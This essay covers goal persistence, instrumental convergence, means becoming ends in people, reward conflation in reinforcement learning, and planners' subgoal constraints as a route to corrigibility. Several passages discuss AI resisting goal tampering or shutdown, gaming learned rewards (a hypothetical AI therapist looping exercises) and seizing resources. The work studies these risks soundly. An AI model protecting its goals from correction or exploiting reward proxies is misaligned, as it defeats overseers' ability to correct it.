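Other philosophers have looked for a reason to be coherent. Bratman has suggested that coherence is part of governing oneself, which people have reason to do for its own sake. Jonathan Way points to a more modest drawback of incoherence. Someone with a goal keeps track of their progress and stays ready to take further steps, and this effort is wasted if they will never intend the means. On this view, people have a reason to drop goals they are not going to act on.

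### A definition for machines

A programmer who wants a machine to drop its goals at the right time needs more exact conditions. Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is choice with commitment* (1990), supplied some in a logic meant both to specify artificial agents and to approximate a theory of human action. They define a persistent goal as follows:

P-GOAL(*x*, *p*) = GOAL(*x*, LATER *p*) ∧ BEL(*x*, ¬*p*) ∧ BEFORE[BEL(*x*, *p*) ∨ BEL(*x*, □¬*p*), ¬GOAL(*x*, LATER *p*)]

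| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *x*, *p* | The agent, and what it wants to be true |
| ∧, ∨, ¬ | And, or, not |
| BEL(*x*, *p*) | *x* believes that *p* |
| GOAL(*x*, *p*) | *p* is true in every future that *x* has chosen from those it believes possible |
| LATER *p* | *p* is false now but will be true at some later time |
| □¬*p* | *p* is false now and always will be |
| BEFORE[*a*, *b*] | If *b* ever becomes true, *a* becomes true first |

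A baker has a persistent goal of getting cocoa if she has chosen a future in which she gets it, believes she doesn't have it yet, and will not abandon this choice until she believes either that she has cocoa or that she never will.

The last clause prevents her from dropping the goal merely because it is raining or because she has started thinking about something else. The rest of the definition requires her to drop it once she believes that she has cocoa or that she will never have any. In either case, no future she believes possible is one in which she lacks cocoa now and gets it later, so she can no longer have chosen such a future. Both conditions depend on her beliefs, so if a neighbour has left cocoa on her doorstep and she hasn't noticed, she keeps the goal.

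This kind of commitment is too strong for a subgoal. If the family calls off the party, the baker may no longer want a cake, but she neither has the cocoa nor believes that she never will, so she has to keep trying to get it. Agents who are committed in this way are called "fanatical". Cohen and Levesque therefore also define a persistent goal relative to a condition *q*, which can be the reason for having the goal. They add a third belief that allows the agent to drop it:

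BEFORE[BEL(*x*, *p*) ∨ BEL(*x*, □¬*p*) ∨ BEL(*x*, ¬*q*), ¬GOAL(*x*, LATER *p*)]

For the trip to the shop, *q* might be "I still want to bake a cake", and for the cake it might be "the party is going ahead". If she learns that the party is off, she can drop the cake, and once she has dropped it, she can drop the cocoa too.

But the formula allows her to drop them without requiring it. Once she believes she has the cocoa, she can't keep the goal of getting it later. If she believes the party is off, she can keep that goal, since she could still choose a future in which she gets cocoa. The definition therefore allows a subgoal to persist after the reason for it is gone, as some habits do. A designer who wants subgoals to end with the goals they serve has to add a rule for that.

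The definition also helps to separate goals from expected side effects. Wooldridge, Parsons and colleagues (2017) use the example of someone who intends to go to the dentist and believes it will hurt, but doesn't intend to suffer pain. In Cohen and Levesque's logic, because she believes every visit involves pain, every future she has chosen contains it, so pain is one of her goals in their weak sense. But it need not be a persistent goal. If she learns that the dentist will use an anaesthetic, she can stop choosing futures with pain in them, even though she hasn't suffered any and doesn't believe it is impossible.

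This works only if her belief changes. If she expects pain until she feels it, she keeps the pain among her chosen futures for as long as the definition requires, so the pain also counts as a persistent goal. Bratman's tests for his two bombers avoid this problem because they depend on what an agent would do if circumstances changed, even if the circumstances never change.

Engineers used these ideas to build belief-desire-intention agents, programs that keep separate records of their beliefs, their desires, and the plans they have committed to. Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, describe three levels of commitment. A blindly committed agent keeps an intention until it believes it has succeeded. A single-minded agent also drops it when it no longer believes success is possible, and an open-minded agent drops it when it no longer has the goal.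 Some programming languages for these agents let them keep pursuing goals they had already achieved or could not achieve, so later designers added further checks.

### Must a rational agent keep its goals?

These definitions cover when an agent may drop a goal, but not whether it has reason to protect the goal from change. Many writers on AI think it does. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, certain subgoals are useful for almost any final goal, so intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Keeping one's goals is supposed to be one of these subgoals. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) illustrates this with a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. If the machine is instrumentally rational, it will by default want to stop anyone from tampering with that goal.

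Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that rationality does not require an agent to keep its goals. They distinguish means-rationality (taking suitable means to one's ends) from ends-rationality (choosing ends on the basis of reasons). The convergence thesis relies only on means-rationality. But an agent that abandons its goal does not thereby fail to take a required means to any goal it has, because it can do everything the goal calls for until the change, and afterwards the goal is no longer its own.

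Suppose Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. Unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose the goal overnight. She paints all day, doesn't press the button, and wakes up with no interest in the wall. According to Southan and colleagues, she is never means-irrational. They accept that pressing the button would have made a blue wall more likely, but they claim that she did not have to press it.

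Critics reply that Marian went wrong on the first day. When she decided not to press the button, she still wanted a blue wall and knew she wouldn't get one without pressing it, so keeping the goal was a necessary means to achieving it. Southan and colleagues answer that goals are a special case. It is ordinarily irrational to deprive yourself of a means you will need, but Marian also deprives herself of the goal, so she never fails at a goal while she has it. The critics respond that means-irrationality is neglecting a necessary means, not failing to reach the goal, and that Marian had already neglected one.

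The critics seem right about Marian as long as she still intends the wall to be blue. If she intends this on the first evening and believes that she must intend to press the button, but does not intend to press it, she is means-end incoherent. On the wide-scope reading, however, she can restore coherence by giving up the goal immediately. Coherence therefore rules out keeping the goal that evening and letting it lapse overnight, but it doesn't rule out abandoning the goal. To that extent, Southan and colleagues are right.

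Marian may still have wasted a day's work and some paint. Andreou (2023) criticised Larry for buying a football net and changing his mind ten minutes later, and would presumably criticise Marian too. But that criticism is based on what else Marian could have done with her time and money, not on the goal of a blue wall.

Another objection is that an agent that doesn't mind losing a goal never really had it, because having a goal includes being disposed to see that it comes about. Southan replies that the thesis is meant to cover any rational agent, however unlike a human being, and that a goal need only be an end the agent intends to bring about. If an agent keeps its goal because it can't change it, that is because of how the agent works, not because means-rationality requires it. Southan also allows that agents may have other reasons to keep their goals. For example, someone who thinks murder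 is wrong has a moral reason not to become a person who wants to murder.

Whether a machine would keep its goal depends on how it evaluates the future. Suppose it will make 10 paperclips today whatever happens. Tomorrow it will make 10 more if it keeps its goal, or 10 cakes if it switches its goal to making cakes.

| What the machine counts | Keep the goal | Switch to cakes |
|---|---|---|
| Paperclips made today | 10 | 10 |
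| Paperclips made on both days | 20 | 10 |
| Whatever it wants on each day | 20 | 20 |

Only a machine that counts paperclips on both days has a reason to keep its goal. A machine that counts whatever it will want at the time would do best to switch to wanting something very easy to make. The middle row describes the machine that most worries writers on AI, and that machine will protect its goal whether or not rationality requires it to. This does not refute Southan and colleagues, because they don't predict that machines will abandon their goals.

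The table also assumes that the machine has only one goal. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that showing that something is useful for a goal does not show that an agent will pursue it, since agents have several goals and won't always sacrifice the others to one of them. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) makes the same point about self-preservation, which may serve one of an agent's goals but not all of them taken together. If Marian also wants her weekends free, keeping the goal of a blue wall may take up more of her free time than the wall is worth to her, and she can then have good instrumental reason to drop the goal.

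## How a means becomes an end

A person can carry on with a means after the end it served is gone. Suppose the baker who needed £200 for a new oven sells her twenty cakes, buys the oven, and a year later is still baking for sale every Saturday. She may have come to enjoy it, she may be doing it out of habit without much wanting to, or she may never have thought to ask whether she has earned enough. Baking has become an end only if she now wants to do it for its own sake. In all three cases, though, the price of the oven no longer limits how many cakes she bakes.

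### Money and virtue

The English philosopher John Stuart Mill argued in *Utilitarianism* (1863) that happiness, which he defined as pleasure and the absence of pain, is the only thing desirable as an end. He admitted that people who love money seem to be an exception. Money, he wrote, is originally no more desirable than a heap of glittering pebbles, and people first want it only for what it buys. But because they associate it with those things, they come to want it for itself. Their desire to own it is often stronger than their desire to spend it, and can keep growing while their desires for the things it could buy fade. On Mill's account, the miser has acquired a new desire. He need not be confusing two activities that both use money, as Aristotle thought moneymakers do.

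Mill thought that people come to love power, fame and virtue in much the same way as they come to love money. To fit this into his theory, he said that a means can become part of happiness, so that someone who wants money for itself wants it as an ingredient of a happy life. G. E. Moore objected in *Hedonism*, a chapter of his *Principia Ethica* (1903), that coins can't be part of anyone's pleasure. He argued that Mill had broken down the distinction between means and ends, on which Mill's own theory rests, by treating a means to happiness as part of it.

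Moore is right about the coins. Mill could reply that the ingredient of happiness is the pleasure of having them, since he says that mere possession makes the miser happy, or that the miser thinks it would. But then money is again a means, to the pleasure of possession. This dispute makes little difference to the question of limits. A man who wants money for a house has a reason to stop when he can afford the house. Once he wants the coins themselves or the pleasure of owning them, he can't use the price of the house to decide when he has enough.

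Mill considered the change a gain in most cases. He thought life would be poor if people could enjoy only what they enjoyed from the start, since pleasures acquired later can last longer and fill more of their lives. He approved of the love of money, power and fame as long as it did not do more harm than good to the general happiness. But he wanted people to love virtue as strongly as possible and for itself, even on occasions when it does no good. He held this view although he believed actions are virtuous only because they tend to promote happiness.

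His explanation is that people need to be able to rely on one another. Suppose a shopkeeper is honest only because honesty brings customers back. When a tourist who will never return overpays, that goal gives her no reason to point out the mistake. A shopkeeper who values honesty for itself returns the money. In this case the change is worthwhile because it removes the limit, since customers could not trust a shopkeeper who was honest only when it was profitable.

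### Motives that outlive their origins

The American psychologist Gordon Allport (1937), in *The Functional Autonomy of Motives*, argued that adult motives in general have this kind of history. He was opposing psychologists who traced every adult interest to a few inborn drives. In his examples, a man goes to sea to earn a living, becomes a wealthy banker, and still longs for the sea. A student takes a course because it meets at a convenient hour and ends up absorbed in the subject for life. A mother who never wanted her child looks after it because she fears what the neighbours will say, and comes to love it by doing so. The need to earn a living explains how the sailor came to love the sea, but not why he loves it now. Allport compared the earlier motive to a seed, which does not feed the tree once it has grown.

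The psychologist William McDougall objected that if practising a means turns it into an end, people should most want to exercise the skills they have practised most. But adults rarely walk or get dressed for the sake of it. Allport replied that a skill motivates people only until they master it. Children learning to walk do it for its own sake, and learner drivers are eager to drive, but once they have mastered the skill, they use it for other purposes. He argued that people stay interested in art and science because nobody ever perfects them.

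If Allport is right, a means that has become an end can still have a limit. The learner's interest in driving runs out when she can drive well, which is a different threshold from the one set by the journeys that made her start taking lessons. The scientist's interest has no threshold. We therefore can't work out the new end's limits, if it has any, from the old end.

Some of Allport's evidence shows less than he thought. In one experiment, rats whose ears had been treated with an irritant were still cleaning them far more than other rats a month later, although a microscope showed no trace of irritation. Rats that had learned a long path to food kept using it for a time after learning a shorter one. Industrial researchers found that workers who had sped up for a special bonus kept up the pace after the bonus ended. None of this shows that the rats wanted to clean their ears or that the workers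 wanted to hurry. Mill had already noticed that people can go on doing out of habit what they no longer want to do. The rats that kept cleaning their healed ears may have had only a habit, unlike the banker who misses the sea, who has a new end.

In 2018 the psychologist Arie Kruglanski and colleagues proposed a theory of when a means becomes an end. In their account, people enjoy an activity for itself to the extent that it has fused with its goal in their minds, so that doing it feels like achieving the goal. They expected fusion to be strongest when the activity and the goal have often gone together, when they resemble each other, when the goal follows the activity immediately, and when few other activities serve the same goal. This would help explain why people come to enjoy cooking for itself more often than filling in tax returns. In experiments that Kaitlin Woolley and Ayelet Fishbach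 published the same year, people who received a bonus immediately found a task more interesting than people who had to wait for it, and were more likely to continue when there was no further bonus.

Fusion is not quite what Allport had in mind. If an activity is enjoyable because it feels like achieving a goal, the enjoyment should fade when the goal stops mattering. But Allport's banker still longs for the sea although he no longer needs a sailor's wages. Fusion may explain how a means first becomes attractive in itself without explaining why the attraction lasts.

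### When the change is a mistake

Allport described a businessman who is already secure but works himself into ill health, and sometimes back into poverty, to carry on his plans. If he still wants security, he is making a mistake by his own standards, because his work now threatens the security it was meant to provide. If he has stopped caring about security and wants only to see his plans through, any mistake is in his new end, as with the miser.

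The unwilling mother's change is easier to welcome. Her original motives would have kept her looking after the child only while the neighbours were watching, but in Allport's story she stands by the child even after it grows up to be a criminal and a disgrace to her. His careful workman is a mixed case, because he can't bring himself to do a slipshod job even when careful work loses him money, which is good for his customers and bad for him. Mill would judge both changes by their effect on everyone's happiness. On a theory like Raz's, the test would be whether the child and the work are worth caring about. On either view, having first wanted a thing as a means counts neither for nor against wanting it as an end.

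### Earning more than anyone can eat

A baker who never asks whether she has earned enough hasn't acquired a new end. In *Overearning* (2013), the psychologist Christopher Hsee and three colleagues tested whether people do this when they have no good reason to. According to the description reprinted in MindBlog (2013), the experiment has two five-minute phases. In the earning phase, participants can relax and listen to music, or press a key to hear an unpleasant noise instead. A set number of noises earns them a chocolate. In the second phase they can eat the chocolates, but they know from the start that they can't take any home.

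Chicago Booth Review's *Why You're Working Too Hard* (2013) gives results for people who could earn chocolates quickly and people who could earn them only slowly. The last row of the table is the product of the two rows above it.

| | Fast earners | Slow earners |
|---|---|---|
| Noises needed for one chocolate | 20 | 120 |
| Average number of chocolates earned | 10.7 | 2.5 |
| Approximate number of noises | 214 | 300 |

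The fast earners ate only 4.3 chocolates on average and left the rest. They could have earned that many with about 86 noises and spent the remaining time listening to music. The slow earners put up with more noise, but far less than six times as much. Hsee and his colleagues concluded that people tend to work until they are tired rather than until they have enough, and called this "mindless accumulation".

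Another explanation is that the participants were insuring themselves because they couldn't be sure how much chocolate they would want. But six spare chocolates is a lot of insurance, especially since the Association for Psychological Science's *High Earnings Can Hamper Happiness* reports that a separate group, who had only heard the experiment described, put the best number at about four.

Insurance can't explain why participants in another experiment earned too much, because there the excess did harm. They earned jokes, and a computer then showed them all the jokes within three minutes, so anyone who earned too many had no time to read them. The best number was about 6.6. Participants earned 11.3 on average, but those the researchers first asked how many jokes they wanted earned 6.9 and were happier at the end.

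In another experiment, participants had to listen to only 10 noises to earn a chocolate, and some learned after earning 12 chocolates that they could earn no more. They could keep listening, but they listened to less noise than participants without a cap, so they do not seem to have enjoyed the work. They also rated themselves as happier than the participants without a cap did.

The participants who earned too many jokes had probably not come to want jokes just to have them, because then they would have had no reason to stop at seven. They still had an end that set a limit, but they didn't think about it while working. Hsee warns that these are only laboratory results. The experiments deliberately removed the good reasons people have outside the laboratory to earn more than they can use now, such as retirement, emergencies and children.

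In 2003, Hsee and other colleagues studied what they called medium maximisation, trying to get as much as possible of something that is useful only in exchange for something else. Given a choice between a six-minute task for vanilla ice cream and a seven-minute task for pistachio, most people chose the shorter task. Other participants had the same choice, but the short task earned 60 points, which could be exchanged for vanilla, and the long one earned 100, which could be exchanged for pistachio. Most of them chose the longer task, although more people preferred vanilla. The points made no difference to what anyone could get. The participants may have wanted the points for their own sake, but they may also have used them as a rough guide to which reward was better, since outside the laboratory a higher number usually gets something better.

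### Pressing for food nobody wants

We can test whether an action still depends on its goal by making the goal worthless and seeing whether the action stops. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) describes such a test, which Adams and Dickinson devised for rats. Hungry rats first learn to press a lever for food pellets. The experimenters then devalue the food, either by letting the rats eat their fill or by giving them a drug that makes them feel sick after eating it. Finally, they put the rats back with the lever but deliver no food, so that the rats can't learn anything new from pressing.

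After moderate training, rats press a lever less for food they no longer want than for food they still want. After extensive training, they keep pressing for the unwanted food. Researchers call this a habit and explain it by a direct link between the surroundings and the movement. Pressing the lever began as a means to food, and the overtrained rats apparently now do it for no end at all, rather than as an end in itself.

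In 2009, Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues reported the same result in people. Sixteen participants spent one day pressing keys to earn two kinds of snack, and 15 spent three days. Each then ate one kind until it lost its appeal. Those who had trained for three days were more likely to keep pressing for that snack. For years this was the only published experiment in which longer training made people less sensitive to the value of what they were working for.

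De Wit and colleagues tried and failed five times to produce the effect. They trained people to avoid electric shocks, to avoid loud noises and to earn points, and twice repeated Tricomi's procedure with food. In one repetition, the 33 people in the one-day group pressed an average of about 1,900 times during training, and the 31 in the three-day group about 8,600 times. The table gives the change in presses per second after they had eaten their fill of one snack.

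| | Snack they still wanted | Snack they had had enough of |
|---|---|---|
| One day of training | +0.42 | −0.24 |
| Three days of training | +0.44 | −0.40 |

The people with more training distinguished between the two snacks at least as well as the others. In the other repetition, 51 people also took a test in which each picture appeared for less than a second, which should favour habits. They had 27 opportunities to press for each snack, and pressed about 22 times for the one they wanted and fewer than three times for the other. The length of their training made no difference.

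De Wit and colleagues suggested two possible reasons why their results differed from Tricomi's. They had reminded participants every day that they could stop pressing if they wanted no more food, whereas Tricomi's participants heard this only on the first day. Tricomi's participants were also inside a noisy brain scanner, and stress may encourage habits. The scanner now looks like a poor explanation. *The evaluation of devaluation* (2026) reports that Gera and colleagues repeated the experiment with a scanner and found no effect of longer training, and that Pool and colleagues also found none in a study at several sites.

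Other methods have had more success. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* (2023) describes a phone game that people played in their daily lives. Longer training made them less sensitive to the loss of the reward, but the players who used the game most, and so trained most, were more likely to stay sensitive to it. In *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* (2025), overtrained people tended to give their practised responses when they answered within about half a second to a second. When they took two and a half to three seconds, the effect largely disappeared.

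The evidence remains mixed. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025), in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, also found no sign of habits, using a test in which the practised response prevents the reward. The most likely explanation is that people do form habits in these experiments but can override them if they have a moment to think. The training may also be too short. De Wit and colleagues cite a diary study in which people took 66 days on average to form a new habit, and some took 254. A baker who has baked every Saturday for a year has been practising for much longer than the participants in these experiments.

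### Rewarding the means

A mistake by the people who train an artificial agent can lead it to treat a means as an end. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can, and a reward function specifies how much it gets in each situation. Designers may write this function by hand or have a program infer it from people's choices. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) show how bad the results can be if the function rewards what people want only as a means.

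In one example, Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream while an AI assistant observes her. If she likes the taste of vegetables, the assistant should cook them more often. If she dislikes them and eats them for her health, it should look for healthier ice cream. Her choice is the same in both cases, so an assistant that rewards itself for whatever she chooses may keep giving her vegetables forever, even if she dislikes them.

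The mathematics depends on the difference between reward and value. The *reward* of a state, *r*, is how good it is to be in that state, apart from what comes later. Its *value*, *V*, is how much more reward than the long-run average an agent can expect from that state onwards if it acts in the best possible way. A tin of cocoa in the cupboard has no reward for a baker who wants only to eat cake, but it has value because it brings the cake closer. A proxy is the reward function that the agent actually receives. It *conflates* reward and value if, apart from differences of scale and a constant, it is a mixture of them:

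proxy = (1 − β) × *r* + β × *V*

The degree of conflation, β, is greater than 0 and at most 1. At 1, the proxy consists entirely of value.

Marklund and colleagues apply this to an agent in a world with three states. It spends most of its time in a common state, where the reward is 0. Each time it tries to leave, it has a small chance, ε, of reaching an instrumental state, where the true reward is −1. It can stay there for any length of time or move on to the terminal state, which has a large reward, *M*. It must then return to the common state.

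Suppose *M* is 20 and ε is 1/50. An agent that always tries to move on spends an average of 50 steps in the common state, one in the instrumental state and one in the terminal state. Each round trip therefore takes 52 steps on average and yields a total reward of 20 − 1 = 19. Suppose also that the proxy is accurate except that it assigns a reward of 1 to the instrumental state instead of −1.

| | Always move on | Stay in the instrumental state |
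|---|---|---|
| Average true reward per step | 19/52, about 0.37 | −1 |
| Average proxy reward per step | 21/52, about 0.40 | 1 |

An agent that maximises the proxy reward will stay in the instrumental state. At each step there, it gets a proxy reward of 1 but a true reward of −1, which is the lowest any policy could get.

The result depends on how hard it is to reach the terminal state. Marklund and colleagues draw the geometry of the problem for ε = 1/15, where a round trip takes only 17 steps. Moving on then gives an average proxy reward of 21/17 per step, or about 1.24. Staying in the instrumental state gives only 1, so the agent moves on, as its designers intended. It would get stuck only if the proxy reward in the instrumental state were more than 1.25.

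We can also calculate how much conflation is enough to keep the agent in the instrumental state. When *M* is 20 and ε is 1/50, that state has a value about 18.3 higher than the common state. If value makes up a tenth of the proxy, the proxy is 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 18.3, or about 0.93, and the agent stays. If value makes up a twentieth, the proxy is slightly below zero and the agent moves on. The agent's choice changes when value makes up about 5.2 per cent of the proxy.

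Marklund and colleagues prove three theorems.

- *Slight conflation is enough.* Choose any degree of conflation, however small. If the proxy conflates at least that much, then in every version of the three-state world with a large enough *M* and a small enough ε, an agent that maximises the proxy earns −1.
- *A common way of learning rewards produces conflation.* Suppose people choose between single steps from the same state, and take into account the value of where each step leads, while the program assumes that they consider only immediate reward. Given unlimited data, and comparisons that link all the states, the program learns value instead of reward.
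- *In the three-state world, this way of learning leads to the worst outcome.* An agent that maximises the learned proxy earns −1 whatever ε is, as long as *M* is greater than (1 + ε + ε²)/(1 − ε²).

The condition on *M* in the last theorem is very weak when ε is small. If ε is 1/50, *M* need only be greater than about 1.02, and it must already be greater than 1 for the trip to be worth making.

Outside this small world, Marklund and colleagues expect trouble when an agent can't often visit some states with a high reward but can often visit some states with high value and a reward well below average. The video game *Montezuma's Revenge* seems to meet both conditions. The player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key, and completing the level ends the game, so the agent can collect the reward for completing it only once. In a 2018 study, Borja Ibarz and colleagues trained an agent on a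 reward function learned from people, and it stayed at the top of the ladder indefinitely.

Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder. Human therapists begin by asking patients to resist an urge for a minute or so, and gradually increase the time. An AI that learned its rewards from therapists' choices might reward these short exercises for their own sake. A cured patient leaves and brings no further reward, so the AI would collect the most reward by repeating the short exercises forever.

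They acknowledge that the theorem about slight conflation covers only the three-state world and that they have not proved a general version for the two conditions. They think real reward functions are unlikely to be exact mixtures of reward and value, although they expect people's hopes for the future to influence these functions heavily. If people compare longer sequences of steps, the program learns a combination of reward and value instead of pure value. The therapist is hypothetical, and they accept that an agent stuck on a ladder in a video game is not a catastrophe.

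In this example, the designers want the agent to pass through the instrumental state once per trip, because a second step there does not bring the terminal state closer. The proxy rewards every step in that state, so a means becomes an end with no limit. The same thing happened in 1998, when Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for getting closer to a destination and it learned to ride in circles. A method that Andrew Ng and colleagues published in 1999 avoids this by rewarding progress and subtracting the same amount when the agent loses it, so the agent gains nothing extra by circling or standing still.

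### Do final and instrumental goals differ in kind?

Marklund and colleagues assume that people have final goals that a program could in principle separate from their instrumental ones. The AI researcher Richard Ngo doubts that the two differ in kind, and compares goals to genes. Plants depend on the genes for chlorophyll, and many other genes have evolved to work with them. The chlorophyll genes are special only because they came early and evolution can't easily replace them without breaking whatever now depends on them. Even so, we could make many correct predictions by treating them as evolution's final goal and the other genes as its means of passing them on.

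Ngo thinks human values develop in a similar way. People start with a few early values and find strategies for achieving them. These strategies become goals, which lead to further strategies. If so, we can describe someone's goals by saying which ones control which others and which are easiest to replace, without calling any of them final. Allport had a similar view of how motives develop, but he still thought a means could become "an end in itself".

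Critics have pointed out that the theory seems to predict too much. Many people never grow to love their jobs, however long they do them, and people often love something the first time they try it, before it has served any purpose.

Another reply compares goals to a company. The founders hire people, who hire others in turn. The company usually gets rid of departments that have stopped being useful, but some become hard to remove and begin to push the founders around. The critic accepts that goals often behave like this but doubts that it is desirable. If the founders could press a button that would keep the company working for its original purposes with no downside, it seems they should press it. Someone else asked Ngo whether a new goal is always bad for the goals a person already has. He replied that it is no worse for them than new employees are for a company's existing staff. He was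 assuming that people can't create goals without making them final in some sense, just as a company can't hire employees without giving them some influence over its culture. If so, the founders could never have such a button.

The assumption is plausible for people, who can't work out every step from their deepest values each time they act. It is less clearly true of every possible agent. In small problems, a computer can calculate what to do directly from a single goal, and Ngo would need to show why larger problems require new goals.

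The most useful reply is that doing something as a means depends on a belief about what it leads to. Someone who eats spinach only because she thinks it is healthy will stop if she learns that it isn't, whereas someone who likes the taste can keep eating it whatever she believes about health. Experimenters rely on the same difference when they spoil a rat's food and watch whether it keeps pressing the lever. But the answer can be a matter of degree, which supports Ngo's doubts about a sharp division. If the baker sold twelve cakes every Saturday while she was saving for the oven and sells eight now that she has it, she was selling about four of the twelve for the sake of the oven.

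## Whether a planner's subgoals inherit limits from its goal

People often can't say how much of what they do is for the sake of something else. A planning program can record exactly what each step in a plan is for, because it adds each one to meet a particular need. We can then examine the plan to see what a goal requires of its subgoals and what it leaves open.

### Working backwards from the cake

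In the late 1950s Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote the General Problem Solver, a program that used means-ends analysis. It compares the present situation with the goal, finds a difference between them, and looks for an action that would reduce it. If it can't take that action yet, making the action possible becomes a subgoal, and it applies the same method to the subgoal. For example, a baker who wants a cake and has none can bake one. If she needs cocoa to bake it, getting cocoa becomes a subgoal, and so does getting to the shop.

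*STRIPS* (Nilsson and Fikes, 1970) described a planner for robots that combined this strategy with automated logic. The description of each action lists its preconditions, the facts it makes true and the facts it makes false. Here is the baker's trip described in this way.

| Action | Preconditions | Facts added | Facts deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk to the shop | At home | At the shop | At home |
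| Buy cocoa | At the shop, has £3 | Has cocoa | Has £3 |
| Walk home | At the shop | At home | At the shop |
| Bake | At home, has cocoa, whole eggs and flour, oven works | Has a cake | Has cocoa, whole eggs and flour |

The planner treats an action as changing only what its description lists. This saves a great deal of work, since an earlier system needed a separate rule to establish, for example, that boxes stay where they are when the robot moves. But it also means the planner can account for a side effect only if someone has included it in the description.

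Later planners could work backwards from the goal. To find what must be true before an action, such a planner uses the rule

requirements before = (requirements after − facts the action adds) + the action's preconditions.

The planner rejects any action that deletes a requirement that must hold afterwards. It also rejects any action that adds none of them, because the plan would be better without it. For the cake, the rule gives the following requirements.

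| Point in the plan | What must be true |
|---|---|
| After baking | Has a cake |
| Before baking | At home, has cocoa, whole eggs and flour, oven works |
| Before walking home | At the shop, has cocoa, whole eggs and flour, oven works |
| Before buying cocoa | At the shop, has £3, whole eggs and flour, oven works |
| Before leaving home | At home, has £3, whole eggs and flour, oven works |

The eggs, the flour and the oven play no part in getting cocoa, but they are on the list throughout the trip because the baker will need them later. After the baking, only the cake is on the list.

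A second tin of cocoa never appears on the planner's list of subgoals, so the planner would not buy one. But the planner also assumes that it has all the relevant information, that actions always work and that nothing else changes the world. A baker who might spill the first tin can't make all of these assumptions.

### Causal links

The order of two steps often doesn't matter, so many planners leave it open until they have a reason to settle it. They then need to check that one step won't undo what another depends on. In 1977 Austin Tate introduced a record for this purpose, now known as a causal link. It lists a fact, the step that makes the fact true, and the later step that needs it. Any step that could come between those two and would make the fact false is a threat to the link.

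The planner can often remove a threat by reordering the steps. In *Automated (classical) Planning*, Fleck gives the example of a plan for making tea, in which one step heats water in the kettle and another pours water into the teapot. Pouring first would leave no water in the kettle to heat, so the planner puts the pouring after the heating.

Reordering steps can't remove every threat. Suppose the baker could also dash to the shop, which is quicker but knocks the eggs onto the floor. From the start of the plan until she bakes, a causal link protects the eggs. She can't dash before the plan starts, and if she dashes after baking, the cocoa arrives too late. The planner therefore has to reject dashing and have her walk instead.

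Causal links also protect the goal itself. Course notes from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, set the problem of having your cake and eating it too. The goal is to have a cake and to have eaten one. There is a cake at the start, so half the goal seems to need no work, but eating the cake would undo that half. The solution is to eat the cake first and then bake another.

When a planner handles subgoals one at a time, work on one can undo or block another. In the Sussman anomaly, a standard example, block C is on top of block A, and block B is beside them on the table. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. If the planner first puts A on B, it has to take A off again to get B onto C. If it first puts B on C, it has to remove both blocks to reach A. The planner has to mix the steps for the two subgoals by moving C to the table, then B onto C, then A onto B.

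Suppose that dashing out would spare the eggs but knock over a neighbour's bicycle in the hall. Neither the goal nor any step in the plan requires the bicycle to be upright, so no causal link protects that condition, and the planner does not rule out dashing.

A designer could add "the bicycle is upright" to the goal, but STRIPS goals describe only how things should be at the end, so the baker could still knock the bicycle over and pick it up afterwards. An instruction to cook breakfast without ever leaving the house restricts what happens along the way, so expressing it requires a richer language for goals than STRIPS has.

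### The cake and the restaurant

In 2025 the AI researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell argued that the constraints on subgoals could make AI systems safer. They imagine someone whose only goal is to bake a chocolate cake. If the oven melts ten minutes after the cake is done, that is fine. But if it melts while they are out getting cocoa, or if they break the eggs in their rush to the supermarket, they can't bake the cake. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that subgoals, unlike final goals, come with implicit constraints against making other subgoals much harder.

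Suppose a chef's only final goal is the long-term success of a restaurant. When a customer orders a chocolate cake, baking it becomes a subgoal. The chef doesn't know what tomorrow's customers will order, so she has reason not to waste ingredients or damage tools she might need for any likely order. She also works with other chefs, so she has reason to put leftover eggs where they will look for them, or to tell them where the eggs are. She will keep plates clean and counters free for her colleagues, and clean a counter herself when she is the best person to do it.

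Wentworth and Lorell think this sounds like corrigibility, which means that an AI system lets people correct it and doesn't get in their way. An AI that treated its task as a subgoal would try to be predictable, keep people informed and leave them the resources they need. Designers would not have to add a separate rule for each of these.

The backward-planning table supports the first part of the argument, since the baker has to get cocoa while keeping the eggs whole. The contrast with final goals is weaker, because it assumes she has only one final goal. If she also wants to bake a quiche tomorrow for its own sake, the cake is still a final goal, but she has to bake it without ruining the oven. Whenever she has more than one aim, her aims limit one another, whether or not one serves another.

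The larger difficulty concerns what the constraints protect. Suppose two restaurants share a food hall kitchen, and one restaurant's cake chef wants the last free counter for a cake that would earn her restaurant £10.

| Who else wants the counter | Her restaurant's profit if she takes it | Her restaurant's profit if she leaves it | Better for her restaurant |
|---|---|---|---|
| A colleague with a £15 dish | £10 | £15 | Leave it |
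| A colleague with a £6 dish | £10 | £6 | Take it |
| The rival's chef with a £15 dish | £10 | £0 | Take it |

The cake is a subgoal in every row. The chef leaves the counter to her colleague only when that earns their restaurant more. The rival could change her decision by offering to pay or threatening to retaliate, but if he can do neither, her goal gives her no reason to consider him. Wentworth and Lorell accept this much, and say that their chef might be perfectly willing to harm a taxi driver in another city.

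The Arbital entry *Instrumental goals are almost-equally as tractable as terminal goals* shows that the constraints subgoals inherit can rule out little. It describes an AI whose only final goal is to make paperclips. One subgoal is to control matter *in a way that doesn't stop it from making paperclips*, and a further subgoal is to explore space in a way that doesn't interfere with controlling the matter. Far down the chain, the AI lays rails for a cart of titanium. Each subgoal has to respect those above it, as Wentworth and Lorell say subgoals do, but the AI still takes all the matter it can reach.

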